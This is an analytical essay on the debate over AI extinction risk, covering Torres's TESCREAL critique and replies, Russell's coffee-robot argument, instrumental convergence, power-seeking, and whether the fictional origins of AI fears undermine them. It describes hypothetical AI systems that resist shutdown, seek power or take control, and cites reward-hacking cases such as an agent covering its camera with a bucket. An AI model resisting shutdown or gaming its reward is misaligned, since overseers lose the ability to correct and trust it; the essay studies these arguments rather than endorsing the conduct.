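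Torres describes the movement as a new secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the purpose and hope that religion used to provide. Torres sees the same disgust with the body in transhumanism as in Christianity, and the same wish to escape it, in this case by uploading minds to computers. In this account, believers expect superintelligence to bring either immortality and endless pleasure or annihilation. Torres once held these beliefs and expected to miss them after leaving, especially the chance of living forever, and was surprised not to. This is useful testimony about what the beliefs can do for a believer, though it comes from one person, who now wants to destroy the movement.

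Other writers have found the same resemblance. Robert Geraci made the comparison with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and Ruby Thelot takes it up in a 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot writes that in both those apocalypses and stories about AI, a time of upheaval has to come before the new Eden. Torres instead describes a fork in the road, where people reach either paradise or destruction.

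### One name for many views

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the fullest published reply, the writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that intelligence should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would look small to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

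Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Some work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

Torres had already conceded part of this. The Salon article says that not everyone who signed the 2023 statement is a TESCREAList, but that many notable signatories are. It adds that at least 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's money comes from the TESCREAL community, and that people like Bostrom developed and popularised the worry. Globaia's simplified guide to the First Monday paper includes a similar caveat, that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

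The concession matters more than Torres allows. Torres doesn't say that Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientists to give the warning, hopes for digital posthumans, only that it is unfortunate that they "jumped on the 'AI doomer' bandwagon". If they accept the case for concern without the ideology, a critic has to answer that case. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres also cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and says that such concerns are "not irrational".

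In October 2026, Torres answered doubts about the label in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres (2026) says that "TESCREAL" is just a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, one that also shows where the worldview came from, and that a TESCREAList is someone who accepts it. The 2023 Salon article had defined a TESCREAList as someone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. The two definitions cover different people. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets and also cares about the far future fits the 2023 definition, but may not want posthumans to replace anyone. The newer definition avoids Brennan's objection, but it requires Torres to show that each person holds the worldview rather than infer it from membership in one of the groups.

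In the same article, Torres criticises journalists who use "AI successionism" for the belief that people should hand the world to AI even if humanity dies out. Torres thinks the term hides how many people want humanity replaced. Many in the movement reject successionism because they want to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

Brennan also defends the thought experiments that alarm Torres, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Analytic philosophers have always argued about repugnant cases, and few of them act on their conclusions. Effective altruists do act on some, as Brennan admits, but they generally treat such reasoning as a paradox to solve. Most people who worry about AI think the danger is considerable and close, so their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.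 Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", because anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change.

That goes too far, because Yudkowsky's answer about survivors depends on how he values the far future, and someone with the same beliefs about AI but different values could easily answer differently. Brennan is right, though, that people would still need to settle the facts about AI if nobody had ever been a longtermist.

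### What Torres now thinks about the danger

In June 2023 Torres seemed to have given up the worry. They wrote in Truthdig that they had until recently found the arguments for an AI catastrophe "somewhat convincing" but had changed their mind. Their main objection was that nobody had explained how an AI could kill everyone. Bostrom imagined swarms of mosquito-like robots emerging from every square metre of the globe, and Yudkowsky imagined bacteria that would hide in people's blood and kill them all at once. Torres argued that if risk researchers reply that a superintelligence would have methods beyond human understanding, they are talking about magic, and then it is just as possible that the AI won't kill anyone. Torres also rejected the reply that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention, because the same reasoning would stop people from sneezing as soon as someone claimed that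 a sneeze might blow up the universe.

In the 2025 bioethics paper, Torres is also "quite skeptical" of the doomers' position. Torres uses a story about a superintelligence that kills everyone, but doesn't endorse the story or the arguments behind it. In a footnote, Torres dismisses a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others as mostly science fiction, because every added detail makes a story sound more believable while making it less probable.

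Both complaints are reasonable, but together they leave a risk researcher with little to offer, since a vague account can be dismissed as magic and a detailed one as improbable. It is more likely that an AI could kill everyone by some method than by any particular one, so an unconvincing example doesn't refute the general claim. Torres can still reasonably ask for positive evidence of it.

Torres had changed position by the October 2025 review. They agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", and reused the ant analogy from 2017, this time with the ants dying under a new road. Torres also asked why anyone would expect humanity to last long beside a system that solves problems too complex for people to understand, which is close to the reasoning Torres had called magic two years earlier.

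Torres doesn't explain the change. The 2025 texts fit together best if the scepticism is mostly about timing, because the review also says that superintelligence is nowhere near. Torres is now more pessimistic about control than Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe that people could in principle learn to build a safe superintelligence. Torres sees no reason to think so, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent safety in a system that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt until someone knows how to proceed safely.

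### An invented danger or a danger of the movement's making

Critics who cite Torres as proof that the extinction risk is made up rely on the 2023 articles. Even then, Torres said that people should care about an AI that might kill everyone, and that the ideologies were the "direct and immediate threat". Since then, Torres has increasingly accused the movement of helping to create the danger it warns about.

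In the Tribune interview, Torres says that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, whose members wanted AGI because they believed it would bring utopia. They also feared it, and the Salon article describes their predicament as a single path to paradise "dotted with landmines". As an example, Torres's bioethics paper quotes Sam Altman, who said in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses the people who warned of a catastrophe, in its headline, of doing their best to accelerate it.

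The claim that AI companies grew partly out of this milieu is a historical one, and Altman's remark is good evidence that some founders knew what they were risking. Torres's claim that the companies arose "almost entirely" because of utopian ideologies is harder to defend. Money, scientific ambition and rivalry would also have drawn people to AGI, and Torres says in the same interview that capitalism is a big part of the explanation.

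On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus found this terrifying. Musk had also signed the pause letter, so if that reading is right, he is a clear case of the person Torres warns about, who fears some kinds of superintelligence but would welcome the right one. In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) attributes such "human extinctionist preferences" to many of Silicon Valley's leaders.

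Torres thinks the movement is creating a real danger that has to be stopped, whereas people who think the danger is invented can ignore the warnings and deal with other problems. Torres and Yudkowsky both want governments to halt work on superintelligence now, for nearly opposite reasons. Torres would like people to value their species as it is and to spend the money now going into AI, about $1.5 trillion in 2025 by one estimate, on health care, poverty and restoring ecosystems.

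Torres wrote in 2021 that the solution was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan thinks Torres has not faced the consequences, since premature babies and many disabled people need technology to stay alive. This is a good objection to the 2021 sentence taken literally, but a weak one to a ban on superintelligence, which would not affect incubators. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for accepting a risk of nuclear war to stop AI, but Brennan has no idea how anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

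A permanent ban would require that threat for longer than a temporary one would. Torres could still consistently accept less risk of war than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky thinks a war that leaves survivors is far better than extinction because humanity might still reach the stars. Torres thinks the two differ only in degree, so a war that killed most people would be nearly as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

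## The risk researchers' argument, which needs no rebellious machine

Torres and Yudkowsky both expect an uncontrollable superintelligence to cause human extinction, but neither thinks it would have to hate people to do so. Risk researchers usually describe the danger as a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal, and they complain that critics who talk about robot revolts are attacking a claim the researchers never made.

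The AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed others in the field about when superintelligence would arrive. Since 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", he concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he had never asked them about a threat. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about the threat. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" or an "existential catastrophe" for humanity, but this combined figure doesn't show how many feared extinction.

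Dafoe and Russell argued that the risk comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with results that people might be unable to predict or undo. It does not depend on a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". They also rejected the complaint that such warnings ignore the benefits of AI, since engineers who study how a reactor could melt down don't deny that it might produce cheap electricity. Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, but still disagreed about many of the details. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

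### A robot that fetches coffee

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The robot's goal is to bring its owner coffee.
2. It can predict roughly what each possible action will lead to, and it picks the action that makes the coffee most likely to arrive.
3. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive.
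4. The robot therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
5. Machines with almost any other goal have the same reason, because a machine can't do much when it is off.
6. If a machine is able to stop people from switching it off, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, it will stop them.

None of these steps requires hatred, pride or consciousness. The second step comes closest to describing a mind, but a chess program also compares the results of possible moves, and nobody thinks it needs feelings to do so. The robot doesn't value its own existence, and it would have a reason to switch itself off if the coffee would arrive sooner without it. Pinker, Zador and LeCun's evolutionary objection doesn't affect the fourth step, which relies only on the robot having a job to finish.

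Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the five means that he expected agents with very different goals to seek: staying in operation, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals. An agent would try to keep its goals because, for example, a robot reprogrammed to make tea would no longer fetch coffee. Later researchers added a sixth means, keeping as many options open as possible. Bostrom stated the thesis cautiously, writing that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would still care about it "to some degree", and only "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

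The sixth step is the easiest to dispute. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off, and that it otherwise always succeeds. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, so it disables the switch. But if its goal also treats overriding its owner as a loss worth more than a tenth of a cup of coffee, that loss outweighs its reason to resist, and it leaves the switch alone.

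LeCun has objected, much as Pinker did, that only "extremely stupid and careless" engineers would build such a robot without obvious safeguards. Russell agrees that the goal needs fixing but doubts that anyone could list in advance everything that matters. In another of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds.

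Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. If the owner of such a robot reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that it is about to do something unwelcome, so it has a reason to let the owner switch it off. So even on Russell's account, a machine with a goal won't always resist being switched off. The argument applies to machines that pursue a fixed goal as though it were everything their makers wanted.

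### How much power would a machine seek?

A robot that stops people from switching it off is still far from taking over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that risk researchers have not shown that one would lead to the other. Bostrom argues that certain means would help with many goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe requires much more, because the agents would have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

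He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, even if power would be useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine would sacrifice humanity to get it.

Risk researchers answer that a misaligned machine might lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, it would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. The known failures he discusses are much smaller. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another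 agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks that failures like these depend heavily on the systems being simple, and that language models are much better at understanding what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can state the right answer without acting on it. Thorstad himself remarks that a machine planning to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing the plan. But his logical point doesn't depend on the conversation, and it puts the burden on risk researchers to explain why a machine's goals would go so badly wrong.

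Some researchers have tried to prove that machines would seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues used a mathematical model to argue that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most possible ways of scoring outcomes. Thorstad denies that such theorems establish the catastrophic claim. Another objection is that engineers don't choose goals at random. They develop and test their products, and customers reject the ones that keep misunderstanding instructions.

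Even researchers who accept instrumental convergence concede limits to what it can predict. *The Veto Variable* relies on the thesis but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". It quotes a philosophical critic who found no general bias towards self-preservation and would give no better than even odds that an agent's choices promote its survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants.

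Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, whose behaviour the instrumental convergence thesis predicts better. The exception makes sense because a coffee robot that its owner can easily overpower gains little by resisting. Someone who expects AI to remain fairly weak can therefore accept the thesis and still not worry much about extinction.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

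The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne put the power of future machines at the centre of their argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for concern to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who expects humanity to survive must reject one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which a premise might fail. AI might never become powerful enough, either because science hits a barrier or because humanity bans the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that do have a reason.

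They find reasons for doubt in each case. They argue that progress, talent and investment all count against a scientific barrier, and that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of factories and weapons could be a threat. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though every developer would have a reason to break it. They think accidents could persuade people to accept a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships.

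Their discussion of goals is the closest to the argument about coffee. They grant that humanity could survive alongside AIs that were indifferent to it, such as one that cared only about obscure mathematics or left to explore space. But computers use energy and materials that people also need, and even an indifferent AI might resist people's attempts to control it. If a harmless AI flew away, companies would build another one that stayed and worked for them.

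The argument doesn't require malice, but part of it relies on an analogy with living things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne support their point about resources by saying that more capable organisms tend to use more of them. Organisms have evolved to survive and reproduce, so this analogy is open to the objection that Zador and LeCun make to other comparisons with animals. The argument would be less vulnerable to this objection if it relied only on what a particular goal requires. For example, more computers would help a system that is trying to prove as many theorems as possible.

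The fourth escape, human oversight, has to work for a very long time. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, the chance of one within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect AI to help make AI safer, but they also expect periods when new dangers outpace the safeguards.

They estimate the overall risk by multiplying the chances that each of the four escapes fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the risk is one in ten thousand. If each has an even chance, the risk is about 6 per cent, more than 600 times as high. The calculation requires optimists to say what they are relying on, but its result depends almost entirely on guesses. It covers a few thousand years and counts humanity as destroyed if people survive but lose the ability to make meaningful choices, so it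 isn't a forecast of imminent extinction.

### Rejecting the robot uprising

Risk researchers were rejecting the story of a robot uprising well before the public dispute of 2023. Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) responded to a period when an American think-tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden had helped edit a collection of essays on superintelligence in which a critic replied to each contribution. He concluded that nearly all serious accounts reject the uprising story, which he called a variation on the golem fairytale, and that the danger comes from indifference. He complained that critics attack film plots and even attribute those plots to authors who have disowned them.

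Yudkowsky warned against "generalizing from fictional evidence" in a 2007 essay. When he brought up advanced AI, people would often mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objected that they were treating films as historical cases, when storytellers invent events to make a good story and a film is no evidence of what is likely to happen. It is just as serious a mistake to expect AI to be safe because Asimov's robots obeyed their laws. Grba, a critic of the forecasts, made much the same complaint about science fiction 18 years later.

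*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) still begins with a section called "The Wrong Question: Will AI Hate Humanity?" The section's title shows that risk researchers want to make their case without assuming that AI will hate humanity, but people can reject a story and still find its ending plausible because they know it so well. Eden himself replaces the Terminator with another fantasy, the sorcerer's apprentice. Still, a critic who thinks people accept the coffee argument because of fiction should be able to say which of its steps nobody would accept without having seen the films.

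### Who is being anthropocentric?

Some defenders of the warnings in turn accuse the critics of human self-regard. They can quote Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which answers objections to the idea that machines could think. One objection, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be so dreadful that people should hope and believe machines can't think. Turing suspected that people liked to believe in human superiority because it seemed to guarantee their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking most highly. He thought the objection didn't need refuting and that its supporters needed consolation instead.

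On this view, the anthropocentric attitude is complacent because it takes for granted that humans will stay in charge. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, has suggested a psychological reason for this complacency. People might find it hard to feel good about themselves if machines were about to surpass them, so they might reject even true information about superintelligence.

This may explain some people's confidence, but Turing only suspected it and Baum only suggested it was possible. It also doesn't fit many of today's critics. Turing was answering people who denied that machines could think, whereas LeCun has spent his career trying to make machines more intelligent.

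Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further in his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*, which preceded his survey with Ambartsoumean. He compares doubt about AI risk with climate change denial, and recalls the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He says that some sceptics know nothing about AI, and others know a lot about it but not about its safety. Some haven't read the literature, some have met only weak versions of the argument, and some have money or a career at stake. He insists that he isn't fear-mongering, because he thinks AI researchers have too little fear.

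The comparison with climate change doesn't work well. Climate scientists have measured the warming, whereas Yampolskiy admits that superintelligent systems don't exist and that nobody can test them. He also defines sceptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of "the AI Safety community", many of whose members presumably joined because they were worried. When critics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes this and adds that facts aren't decided by vote. If so, a consensus among safety researchers can't settle the matter either.

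Yampolskiy's diagnosis has the same weakness as the myth argument. It explains why people might hold a belief without showing that the belief is false, and critics can apply it to him, since safety researchers also have careers and need funding. He acknowledges that he would benefit if his field flourished, and adds that not wanting to be exterminated is another conflict of interest. He proposes that juries of scientists from other fields evaluate the evidence, which would be fairer than letting either side diagnose the other.

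To his credit, he also answers the sceptics' arguments, though briefly. Some people say they could always turn a dangerous AI off, and he replies that they can't simply turn off computer viruses. But a virus spreads through computers whose owners often don't know it is there, while the most powerful AI systems run in large data centres that somebody owns. The reply works only if an AI could copy itself elsewhere or give its owners a reason to leave it running. Swoboda and colleagues did better by testing the critics' arguments without guessing at anyone's motives.

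### What the argument has to assume

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers who study the effects of technology on society, tested the literature more carefully in *AI going rogue?*. They examined the hidden assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. They report that many papers present humans and machines as rivals, and that "a considerable proportion" connect a loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar qualities. Harvey, for instance, expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality.

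This counts against Eden's claim that nearly all serious authors have abandoned such ideas. But Bareis and colleagues don't say how many of the 81 papers make each assumption, and their sample includes some critics of the warnings. It also leaves out books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, which present the impersonal argument at length. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected rigorous reasoning there, so their finding may reflect those journals as much as the case for concern.

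The argument about the coffee robot can do without most of the assumptions they found:

| Assumption | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|
| AI will become conscious or sentient | No. It needs a system that can predict results and choose between actions |
| AI and humans are natural rivals | No. A conflict can be a side effect of an ordinary task |
| Success in games and tests shows general ability | Not in that form, but it needs some evidence that AI will be capable in many areas |
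| AI will surpass people suddenly | No, though slower progress would give people more time to react |
| Researchers can calculate when a catastrophe will happen and how likely it is | No, though governments need some estimate to decide how much to spend on prevention |
| Future people matter enormously | No. The people now alive would also die |
| AI acts as an independent agent | Yes. It must pursue a goal with some persistence and be able to act without permission |

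Bareis and colleagues also object to the view that consciousness will appear once algorithms perform well enough, asking how something so different could come from more of the same. This objection doesn't affect the risk researchers' argument, which requires only the weaker claim that a machine can plan and act effectively, whether or not it experiences anything.

The argument can't so easily avoid the assumption that AI systems will be agents. A program that answers a question and then stops has no unfinished task, so it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that companies want to sell AI workers that pursue long-term goals. That is a reason to expect agents, though not perfectly single-minded ones. Thorstad notes that many arguments for instrumental convergence treat an AI as something that optimises a goal, and that this may not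 accurately describe future systems. People have goals too, but they get distracted, change their minds and settle for less. If advanced AI systems are similar, they will still have the reason to resist described in the fourth step, but it will be much harder to predict whether they act on it.

The other serious complaint is that most of the papers describe AI as though it developed by itself, and hardly mention chips, server farms, investors or governments. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not give priority to such speculative futures. This goes too far, since they also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, and an argument can leave something out and still have a plausible conclusion. But they are right that the omission matters. A real coffee robot would have an owner who pays for its electricity and a manufacturer that can recall it. Both could intervene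 long before it became hard to stop, though they might choose not to. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do consider chips and money, and they think competition between developers would make a ban very difficult even if everyone involved agreed that the technology was too dangerous.

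## Whether the origin of a fear counts against its truth

Stuart Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether or not anyone has heard stories like the golem's. A critic can grant this and still suspect that people find the example alarming because of the stories they grew up with. Even if the critic is right, it isn't obvious what follows about the danger, and both sides often answer too quickly. Defenders of the warnings often say that nothing follows and that it is a fallacy to think otherwise, while critics often write as though the fear's embarrassing origin were enough to dismiss it.

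### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. According to *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, a claim's history may be informative, but it need not determine whether the claim is true. Erol, in *Genetic Fallacy*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes the mistake as confusing an account of where a belief came from with a justification for it. On that description, people can also make the mistake in a belief's favour. Accepting the extinction warning merely because it goes back to Alan Turing would be as bad as rejecting it merely because it goes back to *Frankenstein*.

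The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a clear example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to connect smoking with cancer. When Western countries later considered similar bans, the tobacco industry brought up this history. It was irrelevant, because the evidence of harm was overwhelming and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

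As his title suggests, though, Boudry thinks people make the accusation far too freely. At a Ouija séance, several people rest their hands on a cup, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages that none of them means to write. Psychologists discovered that people steer the cup with tiny muscle movements they don't notice making. Hardly anyone who understood this would go on believing in the ghost, even though it doesn't strictly prove that no ghost ever sent a message. Boudry concludes that the history of a belief is irrelevant only if the belief has very solid independent grounds.

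A reader commenting on the article objected that Boudry confuses whether a claim is true with how confident people should be in it. How people came to believe a claim, and whether anyone has proved it, can affect how confident they should be, but not whether it is true. The reader is right. The history of a fear about AI may change how much confidence people should have in it, but it doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

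Some risk researchers accept that the causes of a belief bear on its reliability. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky finds it strange to suppose otherwise. People can't check the possible games in chess for themselves, but they trust a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they know how its program searches through those games. By the same reasoning, anyone who takes Geoffrey Hinton's word about AI should care how he arrived at his opinion.

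### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes have no connection with its truth. Philosophers have developed such arguments most carefully in debates about morality and religion. Richard Joyce, who used one against belief in moral facts, imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that you had been slipped this pill and had no other reason for your belief, you should stop being sure of it. But the belief would still be true, since Napoleon did lose, so learning about the pill removes your justification without giving you evidence that the belief is false.

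Guy Kahane, another philosopher, calls a process "off-track" if it produces beliefs whether or not they are true. The pill is off-track because it would have produced the same belief even if Napoleon had won. Boudry applies the idea to Freud, who thought that belief in God grew out of the guilt of sons who had killed their father in the distant past. Few scientists now take this story seriously. If it were true, it would undermine religious belief, because the guilt would have had the same effect whether or not God existed.

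Applied to AI, the argument would run like this:

1. People fear that AI will cause extinction because they absorbed stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers.
2. Those stories would exist, and would frighten people just as much, if advanced AI were harmless.
3. These people have no good reason for the fear that is independent of the stories.
4. They are therefore not justified in believing that AI will cause extinction.

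Even if every step is correct, the conclusion doesn't say that AI is safe.

One argument for dismissing the fear of AI extinction is that it comes from fiction, and that the fiction was not based on knowledge of AI. Nobody has properly tested the first claim. The second is better supported, since Mary Shelley and Karel Čapek knew nothing about neural networks. But if Norbert Wiener was right that tales about wishes granted too literally describe a real difficulty with giving orders, the stories are at least partly right.

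Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Someone who has followed the argument about the coffee robot has a reason for concern that doesn't depend on Čapek, even if they first became interested after watching *The Terminator*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

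A critic can answer this with an argument that Boudry uses against religion. Evolution made people too quick to detect other agents, because mistaking the wind for an enemy was safer than the reverse. Boudry thinks this helps explain why people see design in nature, and that the traditional arguments for God's existence are probably elaborate justifications for intuitions people already had. The critic could likewise say that stories make the arguments about AI seem better than they are.

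This worry is fair for any step that relies on a sense of what is plausible. Readers who have seen the films may not notice the gap David Thorstad found between an AI seeking some power and an AI disempowering humanity. Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction is open to the same suspicion, since nobody can retrace the steps behind it.

But the comparison with the séance fails in one respect. Muscle movements explain why the cup moves, so they account for the believers' evidence as well as their belief. If an experimenter blindfolds the participants and turns the board around, the messages become gibberish, as the explanation predicts. Stories about golems might explain why people are afraid, but they don't explain why an agent trained to collect a coin went to where the coin used to be.

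### How much an expert's alarm is worth

Most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on what experts say. A calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much of that reliance the myth argument threatens.

Suppose someone who has heard no expert opinion puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 5 per cent. In 1,000 cases that look the same to this person, AI is dangerous in 50 and harmless in 950. Suppose also that experts would raise the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. They would then do so in 40 of the dangerous cases and 190 of the harmless ones. An alarm means that this is one of those 230 cases, and the danger is real in 40 of them, or about 17 per cent. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' theorem:

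P(danger given alarm) = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose the experts grew up on stories that incline them to raise the alarm either way, with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. There would be 45 true alarms and 570 false ones, so an alarm would raise the estimate to only about 7 per cent.

| How the experts behave | Chance of alarm if the danger is real | Chance of alarm if it is not | Estimate after an alarm |
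|---|---|---|---|
| They respond mostly to the facts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Stories incline them to worry either way | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% |
| The facts make no difference to them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. When they are equal, the alarm is worthless as evidence and the estimate stays at 5 per cent, however strongly the stories influence experts. The estimate would fall only if experts were more likely to raise the alarm about a harmless technology than about a dangerous one, which is not part of the myth argument. The villagers in Aesop's fable were right to stop trusting the boy who cried wolf, but they mistakenly behaved as though his unreliability meant that there were no wolves.

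Discounting the experts' opinions does not weaken other evidence. Suppose an experiment's result is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is harmless. That result alone should raise the estimated probability that AI is dangerous from 5 to about 21 per cent, even for someone who ignores the experts completely.

The influence of stories matters most when people treat the number of worried experts as evidence. If two experts from the first row of the table reached their views independently, their joint alarm would raise the estimate to about 46 per cent, but if both got their views from the same film, the second expert's alarm would add no further evidence. More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and anyone who treats each signature as independent evidence will be overconfident. The same is true if the experts share a forum or a set of textbooks, and it applies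 equally to groups of experts who are not worried.

A critic may reply that the stories have biased the 5 per cent estimate as well. Someone whose starting estimate came partly from films should work it out again without them. But the new figure might be higher. People also dismiss ideas because they sound like science fiction, and anyone who set their estimate low for that reason would have to raise it.

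### The comet and the atomic bomb

Predictions of doom have often been wrong, and some critics take this as a reason to expect the current ones to be wrong too. This argument relies on a track record rather than on the origin of the fear, and it is not fallacious. Insurers similarly use past claims to estimate future ones.

The comet panic of 1910 was a false alarm. Astronomers had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail of Halley's comet, and the Earth was due to pass through the tail in May. Newspapers reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might end all life on the planet. Some people bought gas masks and "comet pills", and others sealed their doors and windows. Most astronomers said, correctly, that the tail was far too thin to hurt anyone.

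People had feared comets as omens for thousands of years, so a sceptic in 1910 could have traced the panic over Halley's Comet to superstition. The sceptic would have been right that the comet was harmless, but the origin of the fear didn't prove it. The comet was harmless because its tail contained so little of the poisonous gas that people feared.

One fear that came from a novel proved well founded. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described a war in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that go on exploding for days. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. The following year, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron would make an atom release two neutrons, and each of those would do the same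 to another atom. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. In 1945, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

In 1933 a critic could truthfully have said that Szilard's fear came partly from science fiction and that the leading expert disagreed with him. But Szilard also had a mechanism that did not come from Wells. Wells's novel appeared 18 years before the neutron was discovered, and its bombs work unlike any real bomb. Szilard didn't yet know which element would sustain the reaction, so for several years even he could not be sure it was possible.

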